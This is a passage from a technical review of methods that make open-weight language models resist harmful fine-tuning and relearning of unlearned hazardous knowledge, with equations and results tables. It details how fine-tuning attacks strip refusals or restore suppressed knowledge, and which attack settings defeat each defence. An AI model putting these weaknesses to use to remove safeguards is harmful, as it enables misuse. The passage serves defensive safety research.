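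This is a risk for methods that relax the penalty during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a KL penalty that weakens over time to stop models from picking up hidden traits from training data. The penalty suppressed the traits while largely preserving accuracy on school mathematics. The same schedule could fail against emergent misalignment, because almost no penalty would remain late in training to stop the misalignment from spreading.

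A provider can apply the penalty again each time a customer returns with more data, but not once the customer has downloaded the weights.

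## Can a model be trained to resist fine-tuning by others?

A drift penalty can't be built into the weights before release. A model has not yet drifted from itself, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero at that point. A developer who publishes the weights has to plan for what the model will become after somebody else has trained it. In general terms, the developer minimises

L_align(θ) + λ R(attack(θ)).

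L_align is the ordinary loss on refusals and useful answers, attack(θ) gives the weights a simulated attacker would reach starting from θ, and R is large when those weights would suit the attacker. The developer applies this penalty during its own training and then releases θ, so any protection has to come from where θ lies and how the losses behave around it.

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) divides fifteen defences by which of these two properties they are meant to prevent. Anchoring defences are designed to keep the loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers (the harmful loss) high. Self-destruction defences let the attacker lower the harmful loss but are designed to make the model's general ability collapse as it falls.

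Providers who run the fine-tuning themselves can use these defences too. The provider does the extra computation once rather than for every customer, and doesn't have to find out which customers sent bad data. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that repairing models afterwards requires knowing this, and that providers rarely do. Two of the best-known methods, Vaccine and Booster, were designed for this setting, so their published results are weak evidence of how well they work against a stranger who has the weights.

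### The first self-destructing models

The idea of training a model to resist later fine-tuning goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted to make adapting a model to a harmful task as hard for an attacker as starting from scratch. To measure this, they fine-tuned the model on a small dataset and compared its performance with that of a randomly initialised network trained on the same data. If the model does no better than the random network, its original training no longer helps the attacker.

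Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), repeats four steps:

1. Copy the model, attach a classifier for the harmful task, and train the copy on that task for K steps.
2. Measure the copy's harmful loss after each step.
3. Change the original weights to lower L_desired(θ) − (1/K) Σₖ L_harmful(θₖ), where θₖ are the copy's weights after k steps.
4. Improve the simulated attacker's classifier and learning rate, so that the defence faces a stronger opponent next time.

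Meta-learning means training a model on the outcome of another training run. Researchers normally use it to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but MLAC uses it to find weights from which a model learns one particular task badly.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to remain able to identify a person's profession while preventing an attacker from fine-tuning it to identify gender. They replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a random network could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples. The attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings. After MLAC, the fine-tuned model identified gender about as well as a random network trained on the same data. Setting K to zero, which removes the information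 from the current model without simulating any training, gave no protection.

Simulating 16 training steps was enough to block attackers who trained for up to 1,000. This is the most encouraging result in the early work, but it comes from a tiny model and a single yes-or-no task that the defenders knew in advance. The defence also included training on the profession task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could still learn other useful tasks.

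### Keeping refusals steady under disturbance

Simulating whole training runs is expensive for a large model. Vaccine simulates only the effect of fine-tuning on the model's activations. Because harmful data make the activations on refusals drift, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, trained the model to keep refusing while they disturbed its activations in the most damaging way they could find:

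min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_align(w, ε).

Here w are the model's weights and ε is a set of vectors, one of which is added to each layer's output. The number ρ limits their combined size. Finding the worst disturbance exactly would be difficult, so Vaccine uses a linear approximation,

ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖,

where g_l is the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the output of layer l. In a model with two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, ρ = 10 gives disturbances of length 6 and 8. Each training step runs the model forwards and backwards twice, once to find the disturbance and once to update the weights with the disturbance in place. On Llama-2-7B, this doubled the time per step from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds.

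Vaccine reduced harmful answers modestly. After fine-tuning on 1,000 film-review examples, 10% of them replaced by harmful ones, the model gave harmful answers 48.2% of the time with Vaccine and 55.2% with ordinary safety training. With 20% harmful examples, the rates were 56.6% and 60.0%. Much of the problem was the safety training itself, which left the Vaccine model giving harmful answers 43.8% of the time before any customer fine-tuning. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 reduced the fine-tuned model's harmful answers from 54.4% to 44.2%, but also reduced its accuracy on the customer's task from 94.4% to 89.0%.

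The direction of the disturbance mattered. With random noise, Huang and colleagues could reduce harmful answers to 53.6% only by letting accuracy fall to 69.6%. With the gradient-based disturbance, harmful answers fell to 49.0% and accuracy was 93.6%.

Later methods change what gets disturbed. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) disturbs only selected layers, because storing a disturbance for every layer takes a lot of memory. VAA (2025) disturbs the weights instead of the activations, and focuses more on whichever group of safety examples the model currently handles worse. LoX (2025) needs no further training. It extends the changes that safety training made to the weights along their main directions, in the hope of reaching a region where further small changes do less harm. Safe LoRA relies on similar directions, and the evidence that these carry general ability as well as safety is a reason for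 caution about LoX.

### Removing what the attacker would reuse

If the features needed for harmful answers are still in the model, fine-tuning only has to reconnect them. RepNoise tries to remove them. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, train the model on the loss

L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful.

The first term preserves performance on harmless text, and the last raises the loss on harmful answers. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise, so lowering it makes those activations less informative about the text. This term is a KL divergence in theory, but in practice the method compares samples of activations with samples of noise, layer by layer, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy.

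The noise term is included because a model can make harmful answers unlikely without losing the features that produce them. When Rosati and colleagues left it out, most of the change in the weights was in the last layers, whereas including it spread the change more evenly through the network.

They then attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by training it on harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset. The table gives each model's average harmfulness score after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. All of the models scored 0.05 beforehand.

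| Defence | 1,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, high learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

More refusal training gave no protection, while RepNoise resisted every attack shown. RepNoise lowered performance by at most two percentage points on any standard benchmark, and the defended model learned five harmless tasks as well as the original did. The defended model also resisted training on kinds of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of the defence, with harmfulness scores of 0.14 or less.

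The protection depended on changes to the network's early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten or so layers while applying the defence, the attacked model scored 0.72 or 0.73, about the same as with no defence. Freezing most of the later layers made little difference.

However, the held-out categories still came from BeaverTails. An attack using HEx-PHI, another set of harmful questions, from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, broke the defence. Higher learning rates and more data could also defeat it. Harmless training may weaken it too. After the defended model had learned one of the five harmless tasks, the weakest attack raised its harmfulness to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that training. RepNoise probably removed the features that BeaverTails questions rely on, rather than the model's general capacity for harmful answers.

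### Slowing the first harmful step

Booster goes back to simulating the attacker, but only for a single step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, minimise

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)],

where f is the loss on refusals and h is the harmful loss. The expression in brackets is the amount by which one step of length α towards harmful answers would reduce the harmful loss. If that step takes it from 3.0 to 2.6, the penalty at λ = 5 is 2.0. If the step takes it from 1.5 to 1.45, the penalty is only 0.25, although that model is already closer to giving the harmful answers. Booster penalises how fast the model can learn harm, not how likely it is to produce harm now. In the experiments, the Booster model did start with a relatively low harmful loss, which then fell slowly.

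The exact gradient of the penalty includes second derivatives, so Booster treats that part as constant. Each update then needs three gradients:

∇f(w) + λ [∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)],

where w′ are the weights after the simulated step. For small α, the penalty is roughly α‖∇h(w)‖, so the method flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. Someone who downloads the model can respond by taking larger steps, or more of them.

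Huang and colleagues tested Booster in a setting where the provider runs the fine-tuning and uses a low learning rate. The table shows the share of harmful answers after Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on film reviews mixed with 10% harmful data.

| Examples | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | RepNoise | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
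| 1,500 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 20.1% |
| 2,500 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 73.1% | 50.9% |

Booster was the best of these at every size and did not reduce accuracy on the film reviews. On Qwen2-7B, it lowered harmful answers from 25.5% to 1.6%. But the protection shrank as the data grew, and in a test with general instructions, Booster lowered harmful answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%. That test used 100 passes over the data instead of 20, which may explain the smaller reduction.

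The method is also sensitive to how it simulates the attack. When the simulation used 20 harmful examples, 54.0% of answers were harmful after fine-tuning, compared with 5.1% when it used 50. Lengthening the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the share of harmful answers from 8.3% to 72.4%, far worse than with no defence. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

Antibody, a 2026 method, combines a similar penalty with a requirement that the model still give a generic refusal after the simulated step. The full method also changes the weight of each of the customer's examples during fine-tuning, which only a provider can do.

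### Tampering attack resistance

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea behind MLAC to language models with eight billion parameters. Its method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), assumes that the attacker has the weights and can fine-tune them freely, but will not spend a significant fraction of what the original training cost. It covers only fine-tuning attacks, not prompts designed to get round the safeguard.

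TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues applied an unlearning method they call Random Mapping to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to restrict hazardous knowledge. When the goal was to protect refusals, they relied on the model's existing refusal behaviour. This initial safeguard does not have to resist tampering, but they found it crucial for keeping the model safe before an attack.

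The rest of the training consists of an outer loop, 750 steps long for hazardous knowledge. At each step, TAR does the following:

1. It picks several attacks from a prepared set. Each one fine-tunes a copy of the current model for 64 steps, with different attacks using different data.
2. It computes a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, on each attacked copy.
3. It computes a retain loss on ordinary text, using the model as it was before the attacks.
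4. It updates the original model with a weighted sum of the two gradients and discards the copies.

The full objective is

λ_TR · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

For hazardous knowledge, λ_TR was 3 or 4 and λ_retain was 1.

**The outer loss.** MLAC raised the attacker's own loss, the cross-entropy on the correct tokens. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. Maximising entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, worked better. The highest possible entropy for Llama 3 is 11.8 nats, reached when the model assigns equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. With the entropy loss, the simulated attackers eventually failed at every step of their training. For refusals,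 L_TR is a preference loss, which is low when the attacked model still favours refusing over complying.

**The first-order approximation.** The developer needs to know how changing the released weights would change the loss after the attack. If the attack is T steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the exact gradient is

(I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) … (I − ηH_{T−1}) ∇L_TR(θ_T),

where θ_T are the attacked weights and H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step t. Calculating this through 64 steps of an eight-billion-weight model is rarely practical. TAR replaces every bracket with I, the identity matrix. In other words, it treats the attack as a fixed displacement added to θ and applies the gradient at the attacked weights directly to the original ones. This is more accurate when the attack is short and its steps are small.

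**The retain term.** The retain loss is

L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²,

where L_LM is the usual next-token loss on ordinary text x, and h_θ and h_ref are the residual-stream activations of the current model and of the model before tamper-resistance training. This is the kind of activation-matching penalty that LDIFS uses, but here it limits the damage the defence itself does to the model.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test covering biology, chemistry and computer security. Guessing scores 25% on this test. They measured general ability with the MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazardous topic. They attacked the models with up to 26 fine-tuning set-ups, most of them 500 steps long. RMU in the table is an earlier unlearning method.

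| Topic | Model | General ability | Hazardous knowledge, before attack | Hazardous knowledge, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | No defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
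| Computer security | No defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Computer security | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Computer security | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The attacks restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, but very little of what TAR had suppressed. TAR resisted these attacks much better than any earlier method. However, TAR lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with about one point for RMU. Many developers would hesitate to release a model that had lost that much ability.

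The averages also include some attacks that did much better than others. TAR's resistance varied against methods such as LoRA and against some learning rates outside the range of the simulated attacks. An attacker can try many set-ups and keep the one that works, so the worst result matters more to a developer than the average. Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that the safeguards survived "thousands" of fine-tuning steps, but changed this to "hundreds" in the later version of the paper.

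TAR protected refusals less well than it protected knowledge. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same Llama model without TAR. This small gain came with a large drop in the model's score on a test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Knowledge may be easier to protect because the defender can aim to make the model completely uncertain about a topic, whereas a model that refuses to help with fraud still has to answer ordinary questions about it.

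AntiDote, from 2026, replaces TAR's simulated training runs with harmful LoRA updates generated from the model's activations, and trains the model to withstand them.

### Making harmful training destroy the model

Self-destruction defences accept that an attacker can lower the harmful loss and try to make the result useless. The most developed of them is SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, trained on the loss

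L_ul + α L_up + β cos(g_a, g_b).

Here g_a is the gradient on harmful answers and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. Their cosine is −1 when they point in opposite directions, so lowering it makes a step that improves harmful answers also worsen ordinary ones. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5. A step of length 0.1 that lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 then raises the ordinary loss by about 0.05. SEAM deliberately creates the kind of conflict between two tasks that A-GEM removes.

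L_ul rewards the model for a high loss on harmful answers. An attacker then has to lower that loss further, and the damage to the model builds up during the extra training. L_up trains the model to refuse the same requests. Removing L_up reduced general ability almost to the level of guessing before any attack. Without the cosine term, the attacks barely affected general ability.

The gradient of the cosine involves second derivatives. SEAM estimates them by moving the weights a tiny distance along a chosen direction, recomputing g_a or g_b, and dividing the change by the distance moved. The distance has to be small for the estimate to be accurate, but not so small that rounding errors dominate. Wang and colleagues used 0.001. Adding the cosine term made training take about three times as long.

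The defence lowered Llama-2-7B's average general-ability score by less than one percentage point, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Accuracy on school mathematics after harmless fine-tuning was 17.3%, compared with 18.8% without the defence. The defended model wrongly refused 16% of harmless requests, compared with 24% for the original.

In one test, Wang and colleagues built the defence from seven categories of harm in BeaverTails and attacked the model with the rest. The table gives the harmfulness score after the attack, followed by general ability.

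| Attacker's learning rate | No defence | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0% / 51.6% | 3.8% / 50.9% |
| 0.00002 | 27.1% / 51.9% | 11.7% / 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% / 50.2% | 1.5% / 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% / 49.1% | 0.0% / 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% / 48.8% | 0.0% / 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% / 48.9% | 0.0% / 26.6% |

Strong attacks wrecked the model, as expected from its design, and the weakest attack worked best for the attacker. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main test met this standard, but the weakest attack in this table did, leaving the model with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% general ability. The model was still far less harmful than the undefended one, at 27.1%.

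When a model self-destructs, the attacker also loses only one training run. Wang and colleagues found a collapsed model extremely hard to restore, but anyone who downloaded the weights can keep a copy and start again with gentler settings.

An attacker could also train on ordinary data alongside the harmful data. Unless the two gradients are exactly opposite, some steps lower both losses. Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against such mixed data. With 20% harmful examples, the SEAM model's harmfulness was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The SEAM model's general ability hardly changed, so in this test it resisted the harmful data without collapsing. Wang and colleagues say future work should examine attacks designed to preserve general ability. They tested models with up to eight billion parameters and do not know whether the method works on much larger ones.

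Two related methods produce the collapse differently. CTRAP (2026) simulates one harmful fine-tuning step, as Booster does, and then trains the resulting model to answer general conversation with a fixed error token. SDD (2025) trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, such as a recipe in reply to a question about forging documents. An attacker who wants real answers to harmful requests has to undo that habit, and SDD is designed so that undoing it also damages the model's general ability to follow instructions.

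### A defence is fitted to its simulated attacker

All these defences assume something about what the attacker will do. Zloczower and colleagues sort the assumptions into four types: a disturbance of limited size (Vaccine, VAA), the harmful features present at the time of the defence (RepNoise), a short simulated attack (MLAC, Booster, TAR, CTRAP), and a trained link between harmful learning and general ability (SEAM, SDD). If the attacker goes beyond what the defence covers, nothing in the released weights keeps the protection in place.

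The RepNoise, Booster and TAR papers report weaknesses in their own methods that fit this account. MLAC resisted attacks about 60 times as long as the ones it had simulated, but no comparable result exists for a large language model. When Zloczower and colleagues ran the same attack on six defences for longer, harmfulness rose in all 72 runs.

The developer could simulate longer attacks, but this favours the attacker. Unless the developer finds shortcuts, TAR's 750 outer steps with 64-step attacks require 48,000 simulated steps for each attack sampled per outer step, and 500-step attacks would require 375,000. The attacker needs only 500 steps for each attempt. Longer simulations would also make the first-order approximation less accurate. And the developer has to choose the length of the simulation before release, while the attacker can decide afterwards how long to train.

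## How can unlearning be regularised against relearning?

TAR guards against relearning by simulating many attacks after the unlearning, which takes a lot of compute. Other methods add a penalty to the unlearning loss itself to make the removed knowledge harder to restore.

### The forget term and the retain term

Most unlearning methods minimise

L_forget(θ; forget set) + λ L_retain(θ; retain set).

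The forget term falls as the model gets worse at the material to be removed. The retain term is a regulariser that rises if the model changes on ordinary material. It can be the usual next-token loss, the KL divergence from the reference model, or the distance between the two models' activations. A provider can use the same quantities to limit drift during a customer's fine-tuning, but here they keep unlearning from damaging the model's general ability.

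The simplest forget term is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so that each step makes the forget set less likely. This is called gradient ascent. The loss on a text has no upper limit, and the steps do not shrink once the model has forgotten the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent soon ruins the whole model, which then writes gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, uses the forget term

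(2/β) · average of ln(1 + (q/p)^β),

where q and p are the probabilities that the current and reference models give to a text in the forget set. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

2 / (1 + (p/q)^β).

With β = 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the text has a tenth of its original probability, and 0.02 when it has a hundredth. The multiplier that Qi and colleagues used to hold opening tokens in place does the opposite, shrinking as a token becomes more likely. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

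Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tested whether NPO could make it forget 10% of the authors. Only NPO with a retain term kept most of the model's other abilities and produced output that a statistical test could not distinguish from that of a model never trained on those authors. Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance, but raising it to 5 made forgetting worse. They suggest that a moderate retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

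Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes activations instead of probabilities. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets it out, the method chooses a random direction u and a length c, and minimises

‖h_θ(x_f) − c·u‖² + α ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_ref(x_r)‖².

Here h_θ and h_ref are the activations of the current and reference models at one chosen layer, x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. The first term replaces the activations on dangerous text with a meaningless vector, and the second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. The developer has to tune which layer to target and which layers to train, according to *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026). The vector's length, c, also needs tuning because the natural size of the activations depends on the layer and the input. *On Effects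 of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) examines this dependence.

RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test of hazardous knowledge. The first version of RMU, called CUT, pushed activations along the difference between the model's activations when told it was a novice and when told it was an expert, rather than in a random direction. On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while general knowledge accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The researchers used Wikipedia articles as the retain set because harmless texts from the same subjects taught the model some of the hazardous material again.

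They also trained linear probes to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that the method had not merely hidden the knowledge. But the forget term scrambles the activations that the probes read, so their failure is weak evidence about what the weights still contain. Tamirisa and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks restored most of what RMU had suppressed.

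### Hidden or erased knowledge

A strong retain term can leave knowledge in place but unused. Suppose the strength of a hazardous answer is a × b, where a stores biology knowledge that ordinary answers also need and b connects it to hazardous questions. Both weights start at 1. The forget loss is ½(ab)² and the retain loss is ½(a − 1)². With a strong retain term, training leaves a at 1 and reduces b to 0, which makes both losses zero. With no retain term, the two weights shrink together. If training stops when each reaches 0.1, the strength of the hazardous answer is 0.01.

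On the usual tests the first model is better, because it gives no hazardous answer at all and its ordinary biology is intact, whereas the second has lost 90% of its biology. Now train each of them on the hazardous answer, with the loss ½(1 − ab)² and a learning rate of 0.1. The first model regains half the original strength in 6 steps and the second takes 24. The gradient for b is proportional to a, so an intact a makes b quick to repair. (The second model has also moved further from the original weights, which some unlearning methods aim for directly.)

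The same thing can happen in a real model because the forget and retain terms measure only the model's behaviour on two sets of texts. Cutting the connection to a piece of knowledge satisfies both terms, and usually disturbs behaviour on the retain set less than removing the knowledge would. Lowering λ helps little, since it also damages abilities the developer wanted to keep.

### Relearning from related data

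If fine-tuning on the forget set restores the lost answers, the model may have learned them again from that data. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, therefore trained unlearned models on related texts that did not contain the tested answers. Such training requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service.

For hazardous knowledge, they used a small set of general texts based on public articles. They then asked 70 of the WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and a language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives average scores for Zephyr-7B after unlearning with LoRA. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term.

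| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The original model scored 5.92, so relearning recovered most of the lost score whichever unlearning method had been used. The judge scored answers on how relevant and complete they looked, not on whether an expert would find them correct.

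The experiments on names are cleaner evidence. Hu and colleagues made a Llama-2 model forget the Harry Potter books, then trained it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. After light unlearning, the model produced the missing name in over 70% of tests. Heavier unlearning made the name harder to recover, and more relearning did not always help.

An experiment with lists of common names helps explain how relearning can restore unlearned text. A model learned lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", unlearned them, and was then trained on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the original data had repeated the pair seven times, 17 steps of relearning brought "Mark" back every time. With three repetitions the rate was 23%, and with one it was zero. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of each token given the ones before it, but the association between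 the two names survives, so relearning "Anthony" can also restore "Mark". Training on gibberish brought the pair back in only 9% of tests, so related text clearly matters.

Relearning easily restored the multiple-choice accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences from the forgotten material. A developer who tested only one of these abilities would misjudge how much had returned.

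### A flat forget loss

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat unlearning as a game against someone who will change the weights afterwards. The relearner looks for a change δ that raises the forget loss, and the developer looks for weights from which no small change can raise it much:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ L_retain(θ) ].

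Let g be the gradient of the forget loss at θ. For a small δ,

L_forget(θ + δ) ≈ L_forget(θ) + g · δ.

The product g · δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g and has the full length ρ, so the relearner's best single step is

δ* = ρ g / ‖g‖.

If g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.01, then δ* is (0.006, 0.008) and the forget loss rises by about 0.05. Putting δ* back into the game removes the maximisation and leaves

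L_forget(θ) + ρ‖g‖ + λ L_retain(θ).

The game therefore adds a penalty on the slope of the forget loss. The gradient of this penalty is ρHg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the forget loss and H is its matrix of second derivatives, so training also reduces how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the attack. This flattens the forget loss around the released weights. Booster flattens the loss on harmful answers in much the same way.

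In practice, each training step finds g, temporarily moves the weights to θ + δ*, computes the gradient of the forget loss there, and applies it to the original θ along with the gradient of the retain loss. This procedure, called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), does not compute H. Researchers first developed it to make models perform better on new data.

Fan and colleagues tested it on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP biology questions. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on 20 to 60 examples from the forget set, for one or a few passes, and averaged the results over five random draws. In the table, lower accuracy on the hazardous questions is better. The original model scores about 64%.

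| Training | General knowledge | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | 60 examples, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| NPO with slope penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO with random noise | 41% | 26% | 35% | 58% | 59% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 57% | 60% |

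SAM slowed relearning considerably when the model was retrained on 20 examples. After one pass over 60 examples, though, the model still recovered about three quarters of what it had lost. Unlearning also lowered every version's general knowledge score from the original model's roughly 58%.

The derivation suggests that SAM and the slope penalty should behave almost identically for small ρ, but after three passes over 20 examples they were 16 points apart. Flatness at the released weights therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless Fan and colleagues tuned one version better than the other. The choice of ρ did matter, since SAM gave little protection at 0.001 and interfered with the unlearning at 0.1.

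SAM also improved RMU, but RMU with SAM resisted relearning less well than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU training only three layers, while relearning can change every layer.

### Invariance across fine-tuning tasks

An honest customer can also restore forgotten knowledge by training the model on something unrelated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, try to prevent this with invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), which minimises

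L_unlearn(θ) + λ Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ(w·θ) / ∂w)², evaluated at w = 1.

L_unlearn contains the usual forget and retain terms, and Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th fine-tuning task. The shorthand w·θ means multiplying the model's outputs by the number w. The penalty is zero when scaling the outputs slightly up or down would not improve performance on the task. The idea comes from invariant risk minimisation, which trains one model to work in several environments. Here each fine-tuning task is an environment.

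This is a weak condition to place on a model with billions of weights. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with logits of 2 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If the first answer is right 88% of the time, the average slope with respect to w is zero. More generally, the penalty vanishes for any model whose confidence matches its accuracy on the task, even if fine-tuning would still change its weights a lot. Something other than strict invariance probably contributes to the results.

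The results are good, at least for harmless data. Wang and colleagues unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned it until performance levelled off on each of six tasks, including mathematics, news classification and film reviews. ILU's penalty used only the mathematics dataset, GSM8K. The second column of the table shows average accuracy on the hazardous questions across the six tasks and three points during training. The last column comes from a separate test with one pass over 60 forget-set examples.

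| Method | Before fine-tuning | During harmless fine-tuning | After 60 forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | not tested | 40% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 46% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 44% | not tested | 46% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% | 50% |

ILU kept almost all of RMU's forgetting through harmless training, and the models learned the six tasks about as well as they did without ILU. Using GSM8K and two more datasets in the penalty worked no better than using GSM8K alone. Using the forget set was less effective, probably because the unlearning and the penalty then pull the model in opposite directions.

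To see why ILU helped, Wang and colleagues compared the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning moved the weights. With NPO, the cosine between the two directions was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning. With ILU, it was 0.09, so the directions were nearly perpendicular. This fits the results, but it describes the protection more than it explains how the penalty produced it.

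SAM resisted relearning from forget-set examples better than ILU did. But its results here differ greatly from those of Fan and colleagues, even though the papers share several researchers and the attacks used the same model and number of examples. Relearning raised NPO with SAM from 26% to 55% in the earlier experiment, but only from 44% to 46% here. The later model had forgotten much less before the attack, so the small rise is weaker evidence of resistance to relearning than it seems.

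Wang and colleagues also compared ILU with TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. During harmless fine-tuning, both methods held accuracy on the hazardous questions to an average of 30%, compared with 39% for plain NPO. ILU took about two hours to train, while TAR took 124. The comparison used only harmless tasks, so it does not show how ILU would fare against the deliberate attacks that TAR simulates.

### A penalty on suppression

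In the two-weight example, unlearning hides the knowledge by cutting a connection. Unlearning could also leave the knowledge in place and cancel its effect on the answer. If existing neurons contribute +3 to an answer, the model can lose the answer because their contribution falls to zero or because other neurons start contributing −3. In the second case, any training that disturbs those other neurons brings the answer back.

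Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. The product is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against it. They made Llama-3.2-3B forget facts about celebrities with several common methods, including NPO and RMU. For most methods, contributions against the forgotten answers grew more than contributions in favour of them shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons".

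Their regulariser, SSIUU, penalises changes in the negative contributions:

L_unlearn + λ Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ(previous step) − Aᵢ(current step)‖,

where the sum covers the neurons whose contribution Aᵢ is negative. Since new opposition is costly, the easiest way left to lower an answer's probability is to weaken its support. The penalty compares each step with the one before it, not with the original model, so it slows the growth of negative contributions without setting a limit on their total.

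Yang and colleagues then retrained the models on 10% or 30% of the forget set, or on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, and tested them on forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data. They tried three learning rates for each kind of data and recorded the highest accuracy, averaged over three runs. SSIUU used gradient difference as L_unlearn.

| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, Alpaca |
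|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 42.9% | 23.3% |
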